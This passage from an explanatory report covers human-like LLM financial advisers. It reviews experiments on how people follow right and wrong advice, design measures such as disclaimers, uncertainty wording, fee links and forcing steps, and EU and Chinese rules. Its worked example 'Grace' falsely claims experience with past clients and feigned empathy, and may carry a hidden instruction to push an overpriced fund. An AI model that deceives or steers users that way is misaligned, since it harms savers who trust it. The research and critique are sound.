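The elicitation stage also caused errors that had little to do with personality. A human expert captured 85% of the preferences. The language-model advisers captured 70%, but only 53% for the investor who liked risk, which is close to guessing. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed. A user who doesn't know the adviser has her preferences wrong has little reason to question a recommendation that sounds tailored to her.

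### Presenting language models as companions

Researchers can test whether people check advice less carefully by keeping the advice the same and changing what people think of its source. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using videos of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In their first study, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video thought language models were more human-like and credited them with more thought and feeling, but did not trust their output more. Their average trust was 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for people who saw the tool video.

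The second study, in August 2025, measured reliance. About 150 people saw each video and another 152 saw none. They all answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. A fictional system called Theta gave an answer and an explanation for each question. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves.

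Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% without a video. The difference could easily be due to chance. The study could also have missed a modest effect, because the margin of error is 3.4 points if each person's eight answers are treated as independent, and larger in practice.

People followed Theta's wrong answers 79.7% of the time and its right ones 70.7% of the time, so advice discrimination was minus 9 points. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer and gave participants no sources. Many participants may have started with a false belief that matched Theta's wrong answer. Because the researchers expected nobody to know the answers, they did not analyse whether the companion video changed how often people followed wrong answers differently from right ones. The study therefore can't show whether the video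 reduced advice discrimination.

Many participants still noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. Overall, participants followed 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. Those who had seen the machine video followed only 57% of the inconsistent ones, and the statistical test supports the idea that the video made them more alert to contradictions. The researchers report no such change for the companion video. Presenting software as a machine may therefore make people more careful, while presenting it as a companion may not make them less careful, perhaps because people already treat chatbots partly as companions.

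The impression the companion video made also faded with use. People who had already answered questions with Theta's help rated language models as less intelligent and knowledgeable than those who had only watched the video did (5.41 versus 5.83 out of 7). That was a sensible reaction, since half of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. A banking assistant that is usually right would give its customers less reason to change their minds.

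A video about language models in general is also a weak substitute for a friendly adviser, because Theta itself had no face or distinctive manner and wrote in the same style for everyone.

### Forgiveness and blame

Human-like design could affect how users respond after they discover a mistake. They might forgive a friendly adviser as they would a person, or feel more let down because it had seemed to understand them.

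In experiments that Ewart de Visser and colleagues published in 2016, participants received advice from a computer, an animated character or a person while the quality of the advice gradually declined. Trust fell more slowly when the adviser was more human-like, which suggests that people forgive such advisers more readily. The researchers called this "trust resilience". It is often a benefit, because a saver who abandons a good adviser after one mistake loses its later advice. But in these experiments the adviser was getting worse, so people who kept trusting it were overtrusting it.

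People may also blame a human-like machine less. In a 2014 driving-simulator experiment by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, some participants used a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice, while others used a self-driving car without these features. The first group trusted their car more and blamed it less after a crash. Another driver caused the crash, so the experiment doesn't show that people would excuse a human-like machine for its own mistakes.

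In customer service, however, Cammy Crolic and colleagues reported in 2022 that customers who were already angry were less satisfied with a human-like chatbot than with a plain one, and thought less of the company afterwards. The human-like design had raised their expectations of what the chatbot could do. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way. Someone who contacts a bank about a wrong charge is more likely to be angry than someone who asks how index funds work.

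In finance, the main evidence is the working paper by Hodge and colleagues, in which investors' reliance on a robo-adviser fell less after a poor result if it had a name, perhaps only because they had relied on it less than on an unnamed one to begin with. All of these reactions depend on the user discovering the mistake, and an investor who overpays for an index fund may never discover it. For that kind of error, the important question is whether human-like design affects how much investors check the advice before they decide.

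### The missing experiment

Very few studies vary both human-like design and the correctness of the advice. The error experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed tested cues such as warnings, explanations and highlighting. Studies of personality often use tasks with no right answer. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for instance, 60 people could adjust a chatbot's personality while they discussed stress, a nightmare or a team project. They reported greater trust and saw the chatbot as more human-like, but the study had no errors for them to catch. The financial experiments also each leave out part of the comparison.

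| Experiment | Human-like design | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hildebrand and Bergner's mismatched portfolios | Form or friendly chat | Wrong only |
| Back and colleagues' trading game | Charles or a button | Right only |
| Greubel and colleagues' two funds | The same for everyone | Right or wrong, at random |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Two personas | Quality varied with the persona |

Finance lacks a 2×2 experiment that randomly assigns people to receive right or wrong advice from a plain or a human-like adviser. The two funds from Greubel and colleagues' experiment would suit such a study, because the better choice depends only on the fees and the amount invested.

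Both advisers would have to give the same recommendation and the same reasons for it. The human-like one could add a name, a face, a greeting and a sympathetic remark, but could not leave out a fee or sound more certain. If a language model wrote the advice freely in each persona, any difference in the results could come from the advice, as may have happened with the extroverted adviser. Researchers could write the recommendations in advance, or have a model write them and then check the content.

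Participants would first choose a fund on their own, then see the advice, and then make a final choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, explains that without the first choice, agreement with an adviser doesn't show whether the advice changed a person's mind or only confirmed what they already thought. Participants should also have access to the official fee document, and the software should record whether they open it. This would separate people who never checked from those who checked and still got it wrong.

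The results could follow several patterns. In this table, the plain adviser's figures are close to those in the fund experiment, and the rest are invented.

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Advice discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adviser | 87% | 66% | 21 points |
| Human-like adviser, if it is more persuasive in general | 92% | 71% | 21 points |
| Human-like adviser, if it weakens checking | 87% | 71% | 16 points |
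| Human-like adviser, if it arouses suspicion | 82% | 61% | 21 points |

If researchers gave everyone wrong advice, they could not tell whether a design was more persuasive in general or made people check less, because 71% would follow the advice in either case. This matters because a more persuasive design helps when the adviser is usually right, but weaker checking never helps, no matter how accurate the adviser is.

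*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a useful example of this analysis, although it compares richer and plainer interfaces rather than human-like and plain advisers. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore followed about 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the wrong advice. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice.

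### How many people it would take

Suppose that 66% of people follow wrong advice from a plain adviser, as in the fund experiment, and that human-like design raises this to 71%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and aim for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The number of people they need is

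people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.66 × 0.34 + 0.71 × 0.29) / (0.71 − 0.66)² ≈ 1,350

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two products measure how much people's choices vary within each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

In the fund experiment, about 300 people received bad advice from each chatbot. With groups of that size, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise of about 10 points or more. An experiment with 50 or 100 people per group could easily find no significant difference even if human-like design did considerable harm.

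With 1,350 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would need 5,400 people. Detecting a fall in advice discrimination would take more, because all four percentages contribute random error. If people followed 87% of the correct advice in both designs, detecting a fall from 21 to 16 points would take about 2,060 people per group, or more than 8,200 in all.

Researchers could save money by giving each person several decisions. If everyone in the wrong-advice groups received four bad recommendations, and the correlation between one person's decisions were 0.2, the study would need about 540 people per group instead of 1,350. Participants would have to wait until the end to learn the results, because otherwise their later choices would partly measure how they respond to errors they know about.

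A five-point rise in following wrong advice would do more harm the more often the adviser is wrong. If the adviser is wrong 10% of the time, the rise leads to one extra bad decision in 200. If a provider steers people towards the worse product half the time, it leads to one in 40. A persona that also made the advice worse could do more damage. Suppose it raised the error rate from 10% to 17.4%, matching the average increase of 7.4 percentage points that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training, and people followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the fund experiment. About one decision in 25 would then go wrong because of the persona. A firm could test whether a persona makes the advice worse before launch, without recruiting participants, by asking its adviser the same few thousand financial questions with and without the persona.

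## Design measures that might restore checking

Suppose Maya has $10,000 to invest for 20 years. She asks her bank's app for an index fund and adds that she is nervous about choosing. The adviser in the app has a photo of a woman and the name Grace, and it replies:

> Hi Maya, it's Grace! I completely understand how daunting this feels, and I've helped so many people in your position. I'd put the $10,000 into the Horizon Index Fund. It's a low-cost way to own the whole market, and I'm sure you'll be happy with it.

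Horizon charges 0.9% a year. The bank also offers a fund called Meridian, which tracks the same index for 0.1%. If the index grows by 6% a year, Maya would have about $26,800 after 20 years in Horizon and about $31,400 in Meridian.

To catch the mistake, Maya needs to suspect the advice, know to compare fees, have an independent source for them, and have time to check. Researchers have proposed many design measures that might help with one or more of these. A good measure helps people tell right advice from wrong, but few studies report how often people follow each.

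### Removing human-like cues

Removing cues could only help with suspicion. Without Grace's sympathy, Maya might feel less pressure to agree and might read the reply more critically.

In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) drew on 20 earlier papers to list nine types of change that could make a language model's replies less human-like, such as dropping "I", avoiding verbs like "think", denying human qualities and stating outright that the system is not human. They then asked 350 people to rewrite real replies to sound less human. For about 80% of the replies, at least one person found something human-like to change. A single line can need several edits, as in "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?", where an editor has to remove a pronoun, an expression of empathy and a personal question.

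Eleven of the papers proposed changes to a system's replies, but only five of those tested whether the changes made the system seem less human. That test is also weaker than Maya needs, since a reply can seem less human and still mislead her just as often.

The experiments on single cues suggest that warmth makes an adviser seem human much more than a name or the word "I" does. Kadambi and colleagues also found that a chatbot's manner had stronger effects on personal subjects, such as relationships, than on factual ones, and a nervous question about savings is at least partly personal. But warmth and an apparent understanding of feelings also predicted how useful and how frustrating people found the chatbot, so removing them may make it worse to use. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold suggest that removing warmth need not reduce accuracy.

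Without the name, photo, sympathy and invented experience, the reply becomes:

> The Horizon Index Fund suits a $10,000 investment over 20 years. It is a low-cost way to own the whole market.

This version is more honest, because software has no memories of nervous past clients. No experiment shows that it would make Maya more likely to ask about the fee. It might make her less likely to ask, because "I'd put" sounded like an opinion and the new wording sounds like a fact.

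### AI notices

A notice that the adviser is an AI costs little to add and takes a second to read, but it contains little that people don't already know. The investors in the fund experiment knew they were talking to software, and about two-thirds of them still followed its bad advice.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing a stronger notice when they showed people a video that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The video made viewers more alert to contradictions in answers from Theta, a fictional system, but overall they agreed with Theta about as often as people who saw no video (75.1% versus 75.8%).

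This extra alertness could not help them in that experiment because the researchers had put contradictions in right and wrong answers equally often, so rejecting every contradictory answer would have thrown out as many right answers as wrong ones. Alertness to contradictions would help if an adviser contradicted itself mainly when it was wrong. Even then, a one-line notice conveys far less than a video of several minutes, and Grace's reply contains no visible contradiction.

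### General disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "check important information" gives users a reason to doubt the advice, but it doesn't tell them what to check. The most favourable evidence for disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024), an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw GPT-4o advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could revise their answer.

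The first group saw plain advice. The second group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The third group saw advice with the model's lowest-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw an argument for an answer, but not the answer itself. The table shows how often people adopted advice that differed from their first answer on the logic questions.

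| | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | Advice discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting reduced the use of wrong advice by 18 points, more than the disclaimer did, but it also reduced the use of right advice by 14 points, so it mainly made people follow the model less. People also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. The disclaimer was the only measure that reduced reliance on wrong advice without reducing reliance on right advice, and it added little reading time.

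The evidence for that success is weak. If reliance means moving more than halfway to the model's figure, the disclaimer lowered reliance in the bean task from 80% to 74% on good advice and from 61% to 53% on bad advice, so it barely changed how well participants told the two apart. The researchers compared three measures with plain advice in four analyses, and only one of the 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement in the ratio of good reliance to bad (p = .04). If none of the measures worked, 12 independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 46% of the time. The probability is lower here because three of the four analyses used the same bean estimates.

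General warnings have been less effective in other tests. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They consider such warnings among the easiest measures to introduce but also among the weakest. Users of a real app would also see the same warning under every reply and may stop reading it.

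*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested the sentence "This is general information, not financial advice" and similar disclaimers for medicine and AI. The 52 participants rated short texts and reported, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end, 3.26 for a banner at the top, and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. Because participants reported being influenced by disclaimers that weren't there, their ratings are not a reliable measure of a disclaimer's effect, and the study provides little evidence about which placement works. A few participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest about its limits, which raised their confidence in it.

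Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people caught more errors, in three different kinds of task, after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. For Maya, such a warning could read:

> This is an automated system. It sometimes overlooks cheaper funds that track the same index, so compare the fees before you invest.

Unlike a general disclaimer, this tells her what to compare. The bank can only write it if it has studied the adviser's mistakes.

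### Wording that states uncertainty

Grace was "sure" that Maya would be happy. People respond strongly to phrases of this kind. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a model's answer, instead of looking it up, when the answer came after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
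| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests as few as 25 judgements per phrase, but the range is too wide to be due to chance. Most people accepted "I would answer it's", even though it expresses no particular confidence. Grace's "I'd put the $10,000 into" is similar.

Expressing doubt improves discrimination most directly when the doubt appears mainly on wrong answers. Suppose an adviser says "I'm not sure" before half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and "I am sure" before all its other answers. At the rates in the table, people would follow 76% of the right answers (0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 4%) and 44% of the wrong ones, so discrimination would be 32 points. If the adviser also said "I'm not sure" before half of its right answers, people would follow 44% of both, and discrimination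 would be zero.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that current methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty often show high confidence in wrong answers. They tested three ways of displaying these estimates with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prewritten replies, half of them wrong. One group saw a single score for the whole reply, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no estimates.

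None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because inspecting the diagram felt like checking. With around 48 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate gains in accuracy. Its results still give banks good reason to test such a display before assuming that more detail makes customers more careful.

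Expressing doubt in plain words has worked better. In an earlier experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, 404 people answered medical questions and could look anything up. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants' accuracy was 63.9% when the AI expressed no doubt, 67.9% when it sometimes used impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but", and 72.8% when it sometimes used "I'm not sure, but". Only the first-person wording was significantly better than no doubt, though the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

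The AI expressed doubt about right answers as well as wrong ones, so its doubts did not reliably indicate errors. They may have helped by prompting people to check other sources. People in the first-person group said they had done their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. People who had no AI nearly always searched, and they got 74.2% correct, slightly more than any group that had it. The first-person wording also made people less willing to trust the system in future, which is a drawback for the provider.

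These results conflict with the advice to remove human-like language. Removing every "I" would also remove first-person expressions of doubt, the form of doubt with the best evidence. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues regarded expressions of uncertainty as human-like, whether the system wrote "maybe" or gave its confidence as a percentage. For Maya, "I'm not sure this is the cheapest fund of its kind" would probably be more useful than the impersonal reply, provided the system has not compared the funds. But a provider that wants to sell Horizon can instruct the adviser never to express doubt.

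### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources make an AI's answers easier to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links with 308 people, who answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI. Half of its answers were wrong, and each answer came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The links led to real, mostly accurate pages.

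| What people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Advice discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination, meaning reliance on right answers minus reliance on wrong ones, starts below zero because the researchers chose questions on which most people's hunches are wrong. When there was no explanation, links improved discrimination by about 16 points by increasing reliance on right answers and reducing reliance on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both.

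An LLM adviser nearly always explains its recommendations, so the second and fourth rows are the more realistic comparison. In those rows, links raised discrimination by less than 8 points, and people still followed 77% of the wrong answers. The smaller gain may be due to chance, since the researchers found no significant evidence that the benefit of links depended on explanations.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any of the links. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to open links. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they did not.

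Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when the AI was wrong. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments found that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim. A link from Grace to Horizon's marketing page could therefore do harm.

Contradictions are another clue that an answer is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the statement that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier for other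 reasons. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so in this experiment, unlike in Theta's answers, a contradiction did indicate an error.

A bank cannot plant contradictions in bad advice, but it can put the relevant facts close enough together for a contradiction to show:

> The Horizon Index Fund is a low-cost way to own the whole market. It charges 0.9% a year (official fee document). The Meridian Index Fund tracks the same index and charges 0.1% a year (official fee document).

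Maya can now see, without opening either link, that "low-cost" is wrong. The fees should come from the bank's product database, because a language model that misses a fund can also misstate its fee.

The investors in the fund experiment also had all the fee information and still followed bad advice, but they had to combine a commission with a percentage. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Comparing 0.9% with 0.1% takes almost no effort. There are therefore good reasons and some indirect evidence for this change, though nobody has tested it with a friendly financial adviser.

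### Several answers side by side

Unlike a person, a language model can generate ten answers to a question at once. Showing all ten might make the software seem less human and reveal which parts of the answers are guesses. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tried this with 19 people at their university. Each person saw one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour.

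The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, perceived human-likeness or mental effort, but with 19 participants the study could detect only very large effects. The interviews are more informative. When the answers to a logic puzzle disagreed, one participant concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another participant thought variety showed how much the model knew, and a third said that a person asked ten times would also vary the details.

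Agreement among the answers could also mislead people. One participant who kept getting the same main answer said they "wouldn't even check Google". Giving Maya ten replies would expose a random error, such as a miscalculated fee, but she would have to read them all. And if the bank has instructed the adviser to promote Horizon, or the model has never received data on Meridian, all ten would recommend Horizon, and she would be more convinced than before.

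### Choosing before seeing the advice

The most demanding measures, which designers call cognitive forcing functions, make users think before they can accept an answer. They come from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty judgement. An AI adviser can hold back its recommendation until the user has made her own choice, so that she can compare the two.

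*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in tasks with a single decision. But in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, three versions of these steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, the users who may need them most. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of forcing steps as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations, like those people have with an LLM adviser.

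Committing to an answer before seeing advice does not make people immune to bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, participants answered before seeing the model's advice, yet when plain wrong advice contradicted their first answer, they switched to it 56% of the time. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't measure the effect of that step.

Making people choose before seeing advice could also make them cling to a mistake. In the fund experiment, most investors with smaller contributions chose the better fund only when they had good advice. If they had first had to commit to a fund, some might have kept the wrong one despite the advice.

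Users should be able to answer "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped choosing that option, although the advice was usually wrong. When they were paid for accuracy, they asked the AI less often, gave more correct answers and admitted ignorance somewhat more often, but still far less than people who had no AI. Maya can reasonably postpone a 20-year investment by a day, but a screen that offers only two funds and a "Buy" button hides that option.

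The main drawback is irritation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Back and colleagues found that many players never asked the human-like Charles for advice, and an extra question might deter more people from asking. A bank could limit the step to large or long-lasting decisions. It would also have to hold back the app's unsolicited advice, which would otherwise reach customers before they had formed a view.

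For Maya, the app could show this before any recommendation:

> Two funds track the same index. Horizon charges 0.9% a year and Meridian charges 0.1%. On $10,000 over 20 years, at 6% growth a year, the difference comes to about $4,700. Which would you choose: Horizon, Meridian or "I don't know yet"?

The recommendation would come next, with the specific warning about fees and links to both official documents. Of the changes to Grace's original reply, the links have the strongest evidence, which comes from a randomised experiment that measured reliance on right and wrong answers. The forcing step and the specific warning have some support from other kinds of task. Removing the name, photo and sympathy has the least support as a way to help Maya catch the error. Nobody has tested the whole combination, and the effects may not add together, because a customer who has just compared two fees may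 see no reason to open a fee document.

All of these measures leave Maya to catch the error. Blanchard and colleagues contrast them with measures that correct the system's output before anyone sees it. If a bank's software can compare Horizon's fee with Meridian's, the bank can also use that comparison to block the recommendation of Horizon. Customers would then need to check only for mistakes the bank had not anticipated.

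## Design norms and legal duties for human-like advisers

A bank that earns more from an overpriced fund may not want to stop its software from recommending that fund. Regulators could require the bank to prevent such recommendations, or they could limit how human the software seems. Scholars disagree about which approach would protect customers better, partly because they disagree about when a human-like cue amounts to a lie.

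### Dishonest anthropomorphism

In 2017 the law professor Margot Kaminski and three roboticists warned that a household robot might close its eyes or look away, leading people to relax while its other sensors kept recording them. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed the idea in 2019 as "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which a human-like cue signals a capacity or relationship that the system lacks, or hides one that it has.

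Grace, the adviser that recommended the expensive Horizon fund to Maya, used several such cues. "I've helped so many people in your position" implied experience with past clients, "I completely understand how daunting this feels" implied empathy, and the photo of a woman suggested a bank employee. Even a job title can mislead, because people expect an adviser to be on their side. Freire and colleagues point out that users easily bring human social expectations to a language model once it is presented as an assistant or companion.

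The claim about past clients is false no matter who hears it. The sympathy is harder to judge, because a user who knows that Grace is software may take it as politeness, like a recorded message that thanks callers for their patience. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2020 that a robot that consistently acts as if it had feelings is not really deceiving anyone, but that hiding a robot's capacity is something like betrayal. If the bank had secretly instructed Grace to promote Horizon, the wrong under Danaher's distinction would be the hidden instruction. But the sympathy may keep Maya from suspecting the instruction, so the two are hard to judge separately.

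### Keeping human-like cues to a minimum

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued since the 1980s that designers should present software as a tool under the user's control, not as a person. One of his examples was early cash machines with names such as Tillie the Teller, which banks replaced with plainer ones. In 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for laws against "counterfeit people", meaning software that passes for a human. A human-like adviser clearly labelled as software might have satisfied Dennett but not Shneiderman.

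The best argument for minimal human-like design by default is that the burden of proof should fall on the bank. A bank profits from a friendly voice if the voice sells more funds, whether or not customers make better choices. The bank can test the voice's effect and customers can't, so it seems fair to require proof that a human-like cue helps customers before the bank adds it. Customers would often lose little under this default, since a robo-adviser builds the same portfolio without its mascot.

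Defenders of human-like design can reply that Bank of America's Erica, with more than 20 million users, has done much better than Tillie. They can also point out that no experiment has shown that people check a plainer financial adviser more carefully, and that some evidence supports using "I'm not sure", which is a human-like phrase. A regulator who restricted names and pronouns would also leave most of the human impression intact, because fluent conversation contributes more to it than either does.

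A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It would forbid the system from claiming human experience, feelings or loyalty it doesn't have, but allow other human-like cues.

### Fitting the cues to the task, the user and the culture

Xiao and colleagues object to treating human-likeness mainly as a hazard. They argue that designers can adjust the overall strength of human-like cues to match the system's competence, and they would judge a design by how well it serves its purpose. They cite benefits in other fields, such as legal tools that non-experts find easier to use. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue against universal restrictions because the same design affected users differently from country to country.

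A bank's AI adviser could be warm with a borrower too frightened to open her letters, and give a plain comparison of fees to someone choosing a pension fund. A single strict rule for both might drive the borrower away and do little for the pension saver.

However, an adviser's competence varies from one question to the next, so no single setting can match it. The bank also controls the setting, and if its tests showed that a warmer adviser sold more funds to nervous first-time investors, it would have a commercial reason to increase the warmth for the people least able to check the advice.

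The national differences are weak evidence against a common minimum standard, because nobody in that study had to recognise bad advice.

### Regulating the advice and leaving its style free

A third approach is to treat the 0.9% fee as Maya's problem and let the bank decide how to present the recommendation. Tom Baker and Benedict Dellaert came close to this view in a 2018 article, where they argued that regulators should make sure robo-advisers are competent and honest and recommend suitable products. One faulty program can mislead far more people than one bad human adviser, but a regulator who examines that program protects all its users at once. Baker and Dellaert did want regulators to examine one aspect of presentation, which was how a robo-adviser arranges the customer's choices.

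The law has long judged an adviser's loyalty without considering the adviser's manner. In 1963 the US Supreme Court heard a case about an advisory firm that bought shares shortly before recommending them in its newsletter, then sold them once the price rose. The Court held that the regulator could make the firm disclose this practice without proving that the firm meant to harm its clients or that the clients lost money.

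The experiment with two funds supports regulating what chatbots recommend. A rule against steering investors to the worse fund would have helped those who followed the chatbot's bad advice, while a rule about names or voices would not. Compliance with a rule on recommendations is also easier to measure. A regulator can test an adviser with thousands of invented customers and compare the fee of each recommended fund with that of the cheapest equivalent, whereas people will disagree about whether a voice is too warm.

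Such tests can't cover everything an LLM adviser might write, particularly late in a long conversation. Even a loyal adviser makes honest mistakes, and people may miss them if its style discourages checking. Duties of loyalty also usually bind licensed advisers, so they may not cover the general chatbots that many people ask about money.

These approaches are compatible, and lawmakers in the European Union and China have adopted parts of them.

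### The EU's duty to reveal the machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads this duty. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

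This duty concerns identity, but the Commission also wants it to help people calibrate their trust and avoid overreliance. An AI notice may not be enough to achieve this, since the investors in the fund experiment already knew they were talking to software.

The Commission lists voice assistants and chatbots in finance among the systems covered. A bank that develops its own assistant and runs it under its own name counts as the provider. Simple rule-based replies do not count as AI, so some questionnaire-based robo-advisers may fall outside the duty. Tools that help staff talk to customers also fall outside it, so this article would not require a European bank with a tool like EricaAssist to tell callers that software had suggested the employee's words.

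One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but the Commission thinks that financial advice is likely to need periodic reminders because people are at greater risk of being misled. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant". A voice system should state at the start that it is an AI, since a distinctive tone alone is not enough. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks what it is or seems confused about it.

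Providers can omit the notice only if the system is obviously artificial, with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of its likely audience. The article allows a human-like style, but a human profile picture or a natural-sounding voice weakens a provider's case for omitting the notice.

Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark content such as synthetic audio in a machine-readable form. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark helps software detect a synthetic voice, but a customer on the phone can't hear the mark.

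Large companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. A practice is illegal only if it meets all four conditions:

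1. A firm markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, human-like design is not illegal in itself. For example, the Act's ban does not cover a companion system with human-like, emotionally responsive features that make it more appealing, as long as it avoids other manipulative practices that are likely to cause serious harm. Ordinary persuasion is also lawful. The Commission associates it with openness about the system's objectives and with accurate, relevant information.

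A firm can break the ban without intending to, because a model may learn manipulative techniques during training. Telling users that they are dealing with an AI reduces the risk of deception but does not guarantee that the system is legal. An occasional false statement may not count as a deceptive technique if the provider has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. However, the Commission is less lenient in sensitive settings where serious harm is likely.

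Article 5(1)(b) adds protection for people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Heavy debt can count as such a situation. One of the Commission's examples is a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive abilities to sell them deceptive investment schemes.

Fines for either kind of manipulation can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. EU consumer law covers more cases, since it prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm. A trader can break it even with accurate information if the presentation is misleading.

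### Suitability and conflicts of interest in the EU

The EU requires financial advice to suit the customer mainly through MiFID II, its directive on investment services. Neither the notice nor the manipulation ban includes this requirement, but the Commission counts MiFID II among the laws that complement the ban. As adopted in 2014, MiFID II requires firms that give investment advice to find out about a client's knowledge, finances, goals and risk tolerance, and to recommend only suitable investments. A supplementary regulation requires them to assess, taking cost into account, whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs.

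On conflicts of interest, the directive requires firms to tell clients whether they considered a broad range of products or only those of companies closely linked to the firm. These duties govern the firm's conduct, whether a person or a program speaks to the client.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's interim measures regulating human-like interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The government had published a draft in late 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots.

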